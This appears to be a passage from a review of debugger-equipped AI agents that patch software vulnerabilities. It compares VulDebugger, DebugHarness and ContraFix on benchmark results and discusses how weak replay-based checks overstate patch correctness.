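Some of the patches the reviewers rejected limited how many times an endless loop could run, without fixing the reason it never ended. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

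### Agents that work back from the crash

If the wrong patches often come from guarding the place where the program crashes, an agent that can trace a bad value back to its source should do better. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Agent That Debugs* with their system, VulDebugger. The agent starts with a condition that would have prevented the crash, such as "this divisor must not be zero". It then pauses the program at earlier points and compares the actual values with what the condition requires.

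In one image tool, a division by zero happened two calls below the main function. The agent traced the zero back through the intermediate function to the main function and put the fix there, just before the value was passed on. A check beside the division would also have stopped the crash, but the program would have kept running with a bad value until it reached the check.

Liu and colleagues tried the system on 50 real vulnerabilities, and compared the patches that survived replay with the developers' fixes:

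| System, all using GPT-4o | Survived replay | Equivalent to the developer's fix | Share equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDebugger | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| AutoCodeRover (searches the code) | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| GPT-4o alone | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The paper reports a success rate of 60%, which counts all 30 patches that passed replay. The share that matched the developer's fix is more relevant to trust, and VulDebugger clearly leads on that measure. This suggests runtime state can raise precision, but the numbers are small, and VulDebugger had another advantage besides the debugger because it also received the condition that would have prevented the crash. The benchmark included only bugs for which Liu and colleagues could derive such a condition.

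Runtime values also misled VulDebugger in one case. It set a breakpoint on a line that the program reached several times. The program stopped there on the first visit, but the crash came after a later one. The agent took the values from the first visit as evidence that a variable had never been set, and diagnosed the wrong cause.

*DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a debugger that can also run a recorded program backwards. The paper illustrates this with a bug in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. One function removed a method but left an old copy of it in a cache, and the interpreter crashed later when it used that copy. The function at fault had already finished, so it didn't appear in the crash report. The agent could work backwards from the bad cache entry to find where it came from.

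Their ablation used DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 200 vulnerabilities in a benchmark called SEC-bench:

| Version | Vulnerabilities patched |
|---|---|
| Full set of debugging tools | 179 (89.5%) |
| Ordinary debugger only | 164 (82.0%) |
| No debugger | 154 (77.0%) |

The debugging tools added 25 patches, a statistically significant difference. They helped most with bugs in which a program uses memory after freeing it, where the mistake and the crash can be far apart. But five bugs were fixed only by the version without a debugger. Most of them involved compiler-optimised code, for which a debugger's information can be wrong or unavailable.

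The debugger accounts for only part of DebugHarness's lead over other systems. DebugHarness reached 77% without a debugger, while the strongest rival is listed at 67.5%. Sun and colleagues took the rival's score from earlier work that used a sample of 80 of the bugs.

A bigger limitation is that SEC-bench, according to *PatchBench*, checks patches by replaying a single crashing input. The ablation therefore shows that a debugger helps an agent stop more crashes, but it doesn't show that a larger share of the agent's patches are correct. *ContraFix* (2026) describes another agent that uses runtime probes and has a stricter rule for accepting patches. A patch must build, prevent the crash on the original input and all available variants that trigger it, and pass the regression tests. The system removes its probes before these checks so that the probes can't affect the result.
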